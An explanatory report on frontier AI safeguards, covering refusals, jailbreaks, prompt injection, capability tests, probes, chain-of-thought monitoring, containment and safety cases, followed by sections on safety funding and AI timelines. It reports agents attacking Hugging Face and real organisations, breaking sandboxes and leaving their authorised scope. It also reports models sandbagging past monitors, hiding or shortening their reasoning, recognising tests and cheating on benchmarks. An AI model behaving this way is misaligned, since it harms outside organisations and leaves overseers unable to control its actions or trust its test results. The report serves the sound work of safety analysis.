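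Astra also did worse than its predecessor, Sol, on this kind of test. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack of this type in 29.2 percent of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Part of the difference may come from Astra's greater hacking skill rather than more frequent attempts, but that skill would still make it more dangerous.

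### Protections against misuse

Developers protect against misuse in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Combining these layers strengthens overall protection, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The benefit is greatest when the layers have different weaknesses. For biological risks, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its filters, so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

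On a fixed set of attacks, Astra refused 98.2 percent of the most severe biological requests, compared with 10.3 percent for Sol, and 91.5 percent of requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI chose attacks designed to beat older models. But half of the attacks came from a program that wasn't used in Astra's training, so memorisation alone doesn't explain its results. Four private companies tried to break the full set of protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI did find some using inside information, and says it has taken measures against them.

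Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. But Astra allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent for Sol.

The longest public record of such tests is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But the attacks became harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's biological protections, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. That is still only a day's work, so such protection may stop a novice but is unlikely to stop a determined expert.

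More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. When the institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The developer's effort on defences mattered most. Some recent systems were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks that anyone could find, and even well-protected systems usually had weaker safeguards outside biology.

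Open models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off the filters. The institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Protecting closed models therefore mainly gives society some months to prepare before open models offer the same abilities without protection.

AI agents also have to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in what they read. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 known attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, down from 27 percent for Sol. An agent that reads thousands of web pages a day may face many more than 15 attempts.

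### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers need to know what a model can do before they can decide how much protection it needs. For Astra, this testing worked. OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, but offered no advice. It succeeded after 29 hours, using previously unknown flaws. That copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its rules for dangerous capabilities, and strengthened its safeguards before the release.

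Hacking is easier to test than biology, because an attack either works or doesn't. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The models weren't supposed to know that exactly one answer was always right, but some early versions of Astra inferred this from the name of a variable in the test. A model that knows this can average 20 percent by guessing, and OpenAI treated a score of 30 percent as a warning sign. The final version of Astra scored zero, below Sol's 7.6 percent, and OpenAI has retired the test.

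Even good tests become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in browser software, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Some of that score may also have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the following year, and used that instead. Developers therefore have to keep paying for new tests to learn as much about the next model as they did about the last one.

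All these tests assume that the model does its best. A model could appear safer than it is by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging without being told to sandbag. But models can sandbag when told to, and Astra can do so without alerting monitors that OpenAI designed to catch it. The tests are good evidence about models that don't try to deceive, which is probably most or all current models, but would be much weaker evidence about a model that does.

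### Looking inside the model

Researchers may be able to catch a deceptive model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. OpenAI already uses probes against misuse in higher-risk settings. If Astra's activations suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another program checks it. OpenAI has to train new probes for every model, but they show that the method can work on the most capable systems.

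Finding deception is a harder problem. The institute trained probes that recognised sandbagging well in small models, on both easy and difficult tasks, but they were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. Detection is difficult partly because good examples are scarce. Researchers can train a probe on models they have told to deceive, but they have no confirmed cases of a frontier model sandbagging without being instructed or trained to, so they can't check whether it would produce the same internal patterns. The institute found that even artificial sandbagging was harder to detect when it came from training a model to imitate a weaker one.

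If inspection worked as well as its supporters hope, a developer could check a model's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a frontier model. OpenAI's main way of catching misbehaviour is to read what its models write while they reason. This method has a weakness, and probes are among the methods OpenAI is investigating to make up for it.

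### Monitoring of reasoning and actions

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read it, compare it with the model's actions, and alert a person if something looks wrong. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra inside the company in which the model uses tools, for example to run code, and nearly all such use by customers. The monitor runs while Astra is working, so it may step in only after Astra has done some harm.

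In one set of tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems. A very sensitive monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every successful attempt. But a monitor that sensitive raises many false alarms, so OpenAI has to use a less sensitive one day to day. Astra sometimes completed the sabotage without that monitor paging the security team.

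OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is much less informative than that of earlier models. Astra writes less of it and has more control over what it writes. When researchers told models to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

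OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so Astra probably still has to reason where a monitor can see it on harder tasks. The company doesn't know why the decline happened. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward Astra for hiding its thoughts, and it thinks changes in the model's design aren't responsible. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra*, doubts the claim about the design. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond "a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but has not said what the limit is.

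This kind of monitoring works because current models can't solve hard problems without writing things down. As they improve, they need to write less. A safeguard can therefore become less mature while researchers are working on it, because the models have changed. The learning curve in the first section doesn't allow for this, since it shows more research always making alignment more likely.

### Containment and the incidents of 2026

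Containment limits what a model can reach, regardless of its goals. Developers run agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), restrict internet access, give each agent only the permissions it needs, record what it does, and encrypt the model's weights. Security engineers understood most of these methods long before modern AI, so containment depends less on new science than any other part of AI safety.

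Isolation and monitoring both failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI noticed only days later. Better use of known methods could have improved both safeguards.

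OpenAI's own account supports this. It says in *Path to Astra* that later tests suggest the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented the attack. Developers sometimes have a good reason to switch safeguards off during a test, to find out what the model can do without them. Keeping the test environment sealed is then more important.

But better containment would not have stopped the agents from trying to leave the test, because their training hadn't taught them that Hugging Face was out of bounds. This part of the failure has more to do with missing science, since nobody knows how to train a model to reliably respect limits it has not been told about. Astra's perfect result on the off-limits server test, which OpenAI designed after the attack, suggests that training can help, but the British institute's hacking exercises show that the problem remains.

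The breaches that Anthropic disclosed later that month look more like ordinary carelessness. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models broke into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Containment failed because people had set it up badly, and avoiding that required no scientific advance. As in the OpenAI case, the models also carried out the attacks when better-aligned ones might have stopped.

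OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised in internal tests, Reuters reported. Training had not made the model reliable, but OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public could use it. Only weeks earlier, the company had presented staying within scope as one of Astra's strengths. It hasn't published enough to show why the newer model did worse, but the most likely explanation is that developers can't yet predict how a change in training will affect this behaviour.

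Containment also has to improve as models do. OpenAI gave its models 22 pieces of software like those in its own sandboxes and asked them to break through. Sol broke through once and Astra ten times. This software is only the first barrier an agent would meet, with others, such as hardened virtual machines, behind it. But a sandbox that was strong enough for Sol may not hold Astra. OpenAI tightened its isolation in August and kept many projects paused until they met the new standard, yet in September another agent got past its internet restrictions.

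### Safety cases

A safety case combines evidence from the other safeguards into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers do the same. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about how to do this for frontier AI is still at an early stage, and they want to rethink its foundations.

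Suppose a developer wants to show that its agents won't copy a model's weights to an outside computer. It could argue that the agents aren't able to, that they wouldn't try, that monitors would catch them, or that security would stop them. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, and it may be enough for weak models. It is much harder to make for Astra, which is skilled at hacking, so a safety case for Astra has to rely more on alignment, monitoring and containment, for which the evidence is less convincing.

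Developers have done parts of this work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote an internal report on its safeguards. An advisory group and the company's leaders used the report to judge that the safeguards were sufficient. The public has seen only a summary. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes, promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

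In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Six days later, the company disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of the models that had broken into real organisations. A model can do that in a badly run test without having harmful goals of its own, so the incident doesn't refute the rating. But readers may expect more from a "very low" rating than Anthropic meant to promise.

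*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, gives three reasons why such verdicts can be too confident. Reading a model's reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, the company may underestimate how often the model knows it is in a test, and many of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model they judge. The critique praises Anthropic's honesty about the limits of its methods and doesn't claim the model is unsafe. Its objections are fair, and some also apply to OpenAI, which used Sol to judge how realistic its simulation of Astra was.

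### Models that recognise a test

Good test results mean less if the model knew it was being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own tests, up to 50.6 percent when Astra reasoned the longest. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Transformer raises the possibility that Astra was pretending to behave well to pass the tests.

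OpenAI tried to check for this by leaving out every task on which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence that the improvement is real, but the check can only exclude tasks where the models wrote down their suspicions. As models write less of their reasoning, the check will become less informative. The decline in monitoring therefore also weakens the evidence for better alignment, which OpenAI partly relied on to justify releasing Astra despite that decline.

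Models can also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then took actions outside their task. A model that behaves recklessly because it believes nothing is real can do as much damage as one that intends harm. The British institute's result is hard to interpret because Astra often considered that the hacking exercise might be a simulation. It was, so Astra might have behaved better on the real internet. The institute is running more experiments to find out.

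These problems aren't specific to one company. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that tests before release don't always predict how a model behaves in the real world.

Even a model that never recognises a test would need a huge number of them to prove that it rarely fails. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about

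$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Apollo ran one version of its research task 20,000 times, with a prompt that explained the harm false data would do, and Astra never falsified anything. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 6,700. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a falsification. Both estimates assume that the tests resemble the situations the model will face later, which is least likely for the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most.

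### From today's models to superintelligence

A superintelligence would differ from any system researchers have tested, but the change from Sol to Astra gives some idea of which safeguards might still work. Refusals became stronger because OpenAI put more work into them. Monitoring became weaker because Astra didn't need to write as much, and sandboxes became easier to break because it was better at hacking. Safeguards that depend on what a model can't do tend to weaken as it improves, while those that depend on the goals it has learned could in principle keep working. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against a misbehaving model and says there is no substitute for it.

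Alignment training may not keep working either, because people might reward a superintelligence for answers that only look good. Nobody can test this yet. Resolution believes a better theory of how neural networks learn could help rule out some kinds of bad outcome in advance. No such theory exists, so this is a stronger argument for funding the research than for optimism.

These gaps also make it difficult to forecast when alignment will be solved. Forecasters can predict when AI will match people at most jobs and later check whether it has. For alignment, they would first have to agree on what counts as a solution, and a company could believe it had one and be wrong. Past trends don't help much. The British institute's figures show that biological protections became about 40 times harder to break within six months, but they cover only two models and one kind of misuse, and monitoring got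 worse over the next generation. Forecasts of narrower results would be easier to check, such as when a team of experts will first spend a month on a new model without finding a universal jailbreak.

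## How fast money becomes working safeguards

Suppose a small nonprofit wants to build a probe that can tell when a frontier model is deliberately underperforming in tests, which nobody can yet do reliably. Before the probe protects anyone, a funder has to approve a grant, and the nonprofit has to hire researchers and get access to a suitable model. The researchers then have to make the probe work, another team has to check it, and developers have to start using it. Nobody publishes how long the whole process usually takes, but funders and research groups have given dates for parts of it. Those dates are enough to see where extra money would shorten the process and where it would mostly go unspent at first.

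### Getting a decision

Deciding whether to fund a project can now be the quickest part of turning money into safeguards. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up his institute. It has cut steps from its reviews, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Other funders' decision times vary a great deal. The table uses figures from Manifund and mixes averages, targets and single cases.

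| Funder and type of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| BlueDot, rapid grants | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund's platform | About a week, as a target |
| BlueDot, career grants | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days to a decision or a call, as a target |
| BlueDot, seed grants | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Up to 3 months |
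| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | Just over 5 months |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | No awards announced after 5 months |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. Manifund reports that Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates the fund, admitted that the process had caused "delays in grant decisions". The company also declined to handle some grants that the fund's own evaluators had recommended. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company had told evaluators that a panel of outside organisations could veto grants, when the panel was only meant to advise.

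One of that round's evaluators describes the work in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work on about 200 proposals. It required an opinion on only 50, which allowed 36 minutes each if evaluators ignored the rest. The evaluator thinks they read no application in full, and guesses that the fund's decisions achieve somewhat more than half of what a better process could with the same budget. If so, better reviewing could be worth almost as much as doubling the budget. The fund replied that proposals had risen from about 120 the year before, and that it had approved over $8 million in April and May through a faster route for urgent cases.

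Coefficient says it is limited mainly by staff time. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, which is about $13 million of planned 2026 commitments per person. Larger grants take less staff time per dollar, because a $160 million grant doesn't take a thousand times as long to investigate as a $160,000 one. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. But large grants probably favour people the grantmakers already know.

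Small projects can still be short of money. A new fund called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026, and its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million paid for only 33 projects. If the other 58 endorsed projects also needed about $30,000 each on average, another $1.8 million would have covered them.

### Finding the people

Hiring takes longer than getting a grant. Resolution aims to have 40–80 staff two years after its launch. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, raised over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It hopes to make three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 and get frontier developers to adopt safety standards. Even on this optimistic schedule, the results would come about three years after the money.

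The number of people working full-time on technical AI safety grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Later counts have tended to include people whom earlier ones missed, so the real growth was probably slower. Training fellowships expect to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, but experienced people to guide them are scarce. If a third of the 600 can supervise others and each takes on three newcomers, the field has room for 600 newcomers, and the supervisors have less time for their own research.

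Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending money, and admits its own hiring may make this worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its first researchers were working on alignment before they joined. If a new group has 60 researchers and half would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, the field has gained 30 researchers, though a funder looking only at the group would count 60. The other 30 may still do better work together than apart, which is Resolution's reason for hiring such people. AI agents could make up for part of the shortage, but experienced people would have to judge their output.

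### Access, waiting and adoption

Chips are easier to get than senior researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, Manifund reports. One year of that compute is worth more than the whole Alignment Project fund. But compute doesn't help outsiders study a model that its developer won't share. If a developer keeps a model private for six months and a nonprofit then takes a year to build a probe for it, the model will be 18 months old when the probe is ready. OpenAI has to train new probes for every model, so the nonprofit might have to repeat much of the work for the next one.

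Some research steps also have to wait for others. Resolution argues that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that share ideas only every six months would get very few rounds of exchange before then. In three years they would get six, while people who work in one building and talk every week would get about 150. This is a good argument for large teams, even if they cost more per researcher.

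Waiting limits how much a bigger research budget can speed up safeguards. Suppose our nonprofit spends one month waiting for its grant, six hiring, three getting model access, twelve doing the research, four having another team check the results, and six waiting for a developer to adopt the probe, for a total of 32 months. If ten times the money halved the research time, the total would fall only to 26 months. Arranging model access during the hiring would save three months and cost almost nothing. These durations are invented, but as long as research is only one of several steps, speeding it up will shorten only part of the total.

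Researchers may also have to start over after the checks, as happened when a method from Wen and colleagues' experiment made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training. A funder would have been wrong to count the original result as a finished safeguard.

Developers have sometimes taken years to adopt new safety methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and the method became standard in popular chatbots about five years later. That was a favourable case, because some of its inventors worked for the developers that later used it, and it made the products better. Developers can move much faster when they already know what to do, as when OpenAI tightened the isolation of its agents within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Adopting the nonprofit's probe would take a length of time between these two,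 and a developer might reasonably refuse it if it raised many false alarms or slowed the model down.

### What ten times the money buys

Even without any waiting, research would probably speed up by less than the budget grows. A field tends to hire its best people and try its best ideas first, and as more groups join, some of them duplicate each other's work. A common way to describe this is

$$\text{pace} = M^{a},$$

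where $M$ is the number of times the budget has grown and $a$ is an exponent between zero and one. If $a$ is 0.3, ten times the money makes research $10^{0.3} \approx 2$ times as fast. The foundations and other funders in Manifund's bulletin plan to give about 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so the table includes that case.

| Exponent | Pace with 3.3 times the money | Pace with 10 times the money | Money needed to double the pace |
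|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 2 times |

At an exponent of 0.3, multiplying the yearly budget by ten cuts a ten-year programme to five years and makes its total cost five times as high. That is very poor value for a funder with plenty of time, but it could be well worth the money if the funder believes that safeguards finished after year six will be useless.

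Nobody has measured the exponent for AI safety. Gan assumes 0.5 for the part of safety progress that depends on compute. Other fields give some idea of how severe the problem can get. Charles Jones and three other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their estimate shows how much harder advances become as a field uses up its easier ideas, but we can't use it to work out the exponent for AI safety because it doesn't measure what happens when a young field suddenly gets more money.

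AI safety may gain more from extra money than an older field would, because some parts of it have had so little. Resolution says there is no large organisation for alignment theory. The first well-run one might achieve close to twice as much with twice the funding, while the tenth group to build a test for hacking ability adds much less. How a funder divides a tenfold increase could therefore matter more than the average exponent.

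The returns will also be worse if the money arrives suddenly. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled a scenario in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders begin giving on a large scale in 2028. The money available that year is 31 times what the field received in 2025, but the field can responsibly use only 4.2 times the 2025 amount. About $20 billion in unspent money builds up by 2032, and the field can't use the full yearly amount until 2033.

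Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its estimate of how much money the field can use already looks low. The estimate for 2028 is $920 million, while Coefficient alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. Both figures can be right, because Chuzeville uses a narrower definition of AI safety and commitments pay out over several years. But if the model is roughly right about how much the field can use, some of the grants funders are making now will be hard to spend well.

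### Spending early or late

Whether spreading money evenly or saving it for later is better than a wasteful rush depends on the kind of work. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Distant threats are hard to make out. A researcher who starts decades ahead may study the wrong danger, solve a problem that others would have solved anyway, or struggle with something that later tools make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

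Other work is more valuable early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. The benefits of training and better management last longer if they start earlier. Recruiting can build on itself, and Ord suggested that an hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse. Research that has to go through many stages in order also needs an early start. He was least certain about this point, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

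Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on finding the right direction and building up people and resources, and doing more of the technical research later. He later added Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing some of the research early, as a hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected. In that case, few people will have worked on it, so each extra piece of work will matter more.

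When Ord wrote, experts in a recent survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent of them gave even odds by 2050. The same reasoning leads to different advice when there is less time. Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of research to train three newcomers, each of whom then does half as much as the mentor could. Together they produce one and a half years' worth of the mentor's work each year, so they make up for the lost year eight months after the training ends. If superintelligence is ten years away when the training starts, the field gets 13.5 years of work in exchange for one, but if it is 18 months away, the newcomers have time to replace only nine months of the lost year.

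Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can study systems that deceive testers and break out of sandboxes, which nobody could do in 2014. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, which is a reason to keep some money in reserve. But an organisation that only starts hiring then would miss that period, so a reserve is useful mainly to groups that already have staff, security and access to models.

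Nobody knows how much time there is. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for that uncertainty and choose a portfolio of work. Coefficient does something similar, with one team working out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years and the others funding work that makes sense across a range of arrival dates.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

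A safeguard that also improves the product gets adopted faster, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, but it may also bring superintelligence closer. If a project brings mature safeguards forward by six months and superintelligence by two, the world has four more months to spare. If the numbers are reversed, the project has done harm, even if all its papers were about safety. Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, but to review its results for such dual uses first.

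A funder also needs to know whether a safety result is more than a by-product of more capable models. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared the safety and capability scores of dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose and fell with general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, followed capability closely, while more capable models tended to score worse on MACHIAVELLI, another safety benchmark.

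Safety gains that come with capability are still real. A model that understands chemistry better may also be better at recognising a dangerous request. But developers would have made that gain anyway by building a stronger model, so safety funders don't need to pay for it. Suppose a safety score usually rises by two points for each point of capability. If a new model gains five points of capability and 12 points of safety, capability explains ten of the 12, and a safety grant could have bought at most the other two. Ren and colleagues call improvement beyond what capability explains "differential safety progress". They also warn that a benchmark whose scores don't rise with capability might still measure nothing useful.

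Later tests suggest that the problem varies between benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They compared how different tests ranked the models, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while its success at recognising safe records had a correlation of only 0.16. So the same benchmark can appear to measure mostly capability or something else, depending on which score a developer reports.

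The usual R-Judge score has another weakness. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69.$$

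That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although the program hasn't read anything.

Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks rather than refuse them. On AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the safest score among 18 models came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did poorly on a hard science test. The scoring doesn't separate refusal from failure, so this result may partly reflect incompetence. In another of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, models with more general knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. With so few models, these correlations are fragile. A strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks appeared among the first seven models and vanished when the team tested 18.

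Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ, for example, was designed to test social bias, but its accuracy scores agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. Because "bias" covers many things, two tests of it can disagree without either being bad, but a funder can't treat a better score on one as progress on the whole problem.

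*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that behaviours such as honesty and resistance to manipulation tend to go together, much as different mental abilities do, so there may be a general quality of alignment that researchers can measure. It also cites the MASK benchmark, on which a model's honesty showed no relation to its capability. If that result holds for current models, honesty won't improve just because models get stronger, so safety money is better spent on honesty than on something that would improve anyway.

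### What crash programmes bought

People who hope money could make up for a late start sometimes cite Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. The government announced it in May 2020 with about $10 billion, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. If a large budget could bring safeguards for superintelligence into general use in seven months, current spending would matter much less.

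But most of the science existed before the money arrived. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, and had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteers in March, two months before the programme began. The government mainly paid to run steps at the same time that normally happen one after another. Companies built up production during the trials, at the risk of having to throw the doses away. The programme also backed six vaccines based on three different technologies, because nobody knew which would work. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was the first that regulators authorised. Pfizer took no government money to develop it, though it had a large advance order.

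In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and foundations have since spent many billions of dollars on the search, but no vaccine has been approved. HIV changes quickly and hides in the body's own cells. Most people recover from Covid-19, but almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so researchers have had no successful immune response to copy.

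Containment and security resemble developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Engineers already know most of the methods, so a large budget could plausibly bring results within a year. Aligning a superintelligence looks more like developing an HIV vaccine, because the target changes with each model and nobody has a working example to copy. Researchers also lack a clear test. Vaccine companies gave tens of thousands of volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and counted who fell ill, but nobody can run a trial like that on a system that might take over if the safeguard fails.

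Backing several methods at once still makes sense for alignment, and Resolution plans to do so. If five methods each have a 20 percent chance of working, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is about 67 percent. If all five depend on the same mistaken idea about how models learn, the chance could be close to zero. A crash programme would therefore gain more from researchers who disagree with one another than from five similar teams.

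### Measuring the return

Funders could learn much more about what their money achieves by recording, for each grant, the dates of the first conversation, the payment, the first hire, the first result, the first successful check by another team and the first use on a frontier model. Developers would have to say which outside ideas they had adopted and when. Counting papers would be easier but less useful, especially as AI agents write more of them.

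Dates alone wouldn't show what would have happened without the grant, so funders could also compare projects that barely got money with similar ones that barely missed out. The 91 projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed would be a good place to start, since 58 of them got nothing from that round. Better still, a funder could choose by lottery among proposals that its reviewers rated about equally, which would be reasonably fair because the reviewers had little reason to prefer one over another.

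The results need a measure that doesn't simply follow capability. One candidate is the time experts need to break a safeguard on the newest models, which the UK AI Security Institute already records for misuse. If two areas of research start from a similar position, and the one with four times as much money improves its safeguards twice as fast, the exponent is about 0.5. One such comparison would prove little, but ten or twenty could show whether the true figure is nearer 0.3 or 0.7. Doubling the pace would take ten times the money at 0.3, but less than three times at 0.7. Because hiring and research are slow, the comparisons would take at least two or three years, and funders will have to commit much of their money before they have the results.

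## How much time is left and how the odds move

A grant-funded study that takes two or three years helps only if superintelligence is at least that far away. Nobody can directly measure how much time is left, so people look at tests of which tasks AI systems can finish and at developers' records of how much AI speeds up their own research. They then have to guess how far today's systems are from superintelligence.

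### Progress in human hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates it by giving models software tasks that people have also done. According to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. A forum post on a later update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months.

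The choice between those two rates shifts the forecast by about a year and a half. In early 2026 the best model on METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, could do tasks of about 4 hours with 80 percent success, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 5.4 more doublings. Models would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2029 at the slower one.

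METR's measurements became less precise just as the horizons became long enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left few that could show its limit, so METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating also makes the estimates less certain. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. Its estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

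In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that measurement is becoming harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

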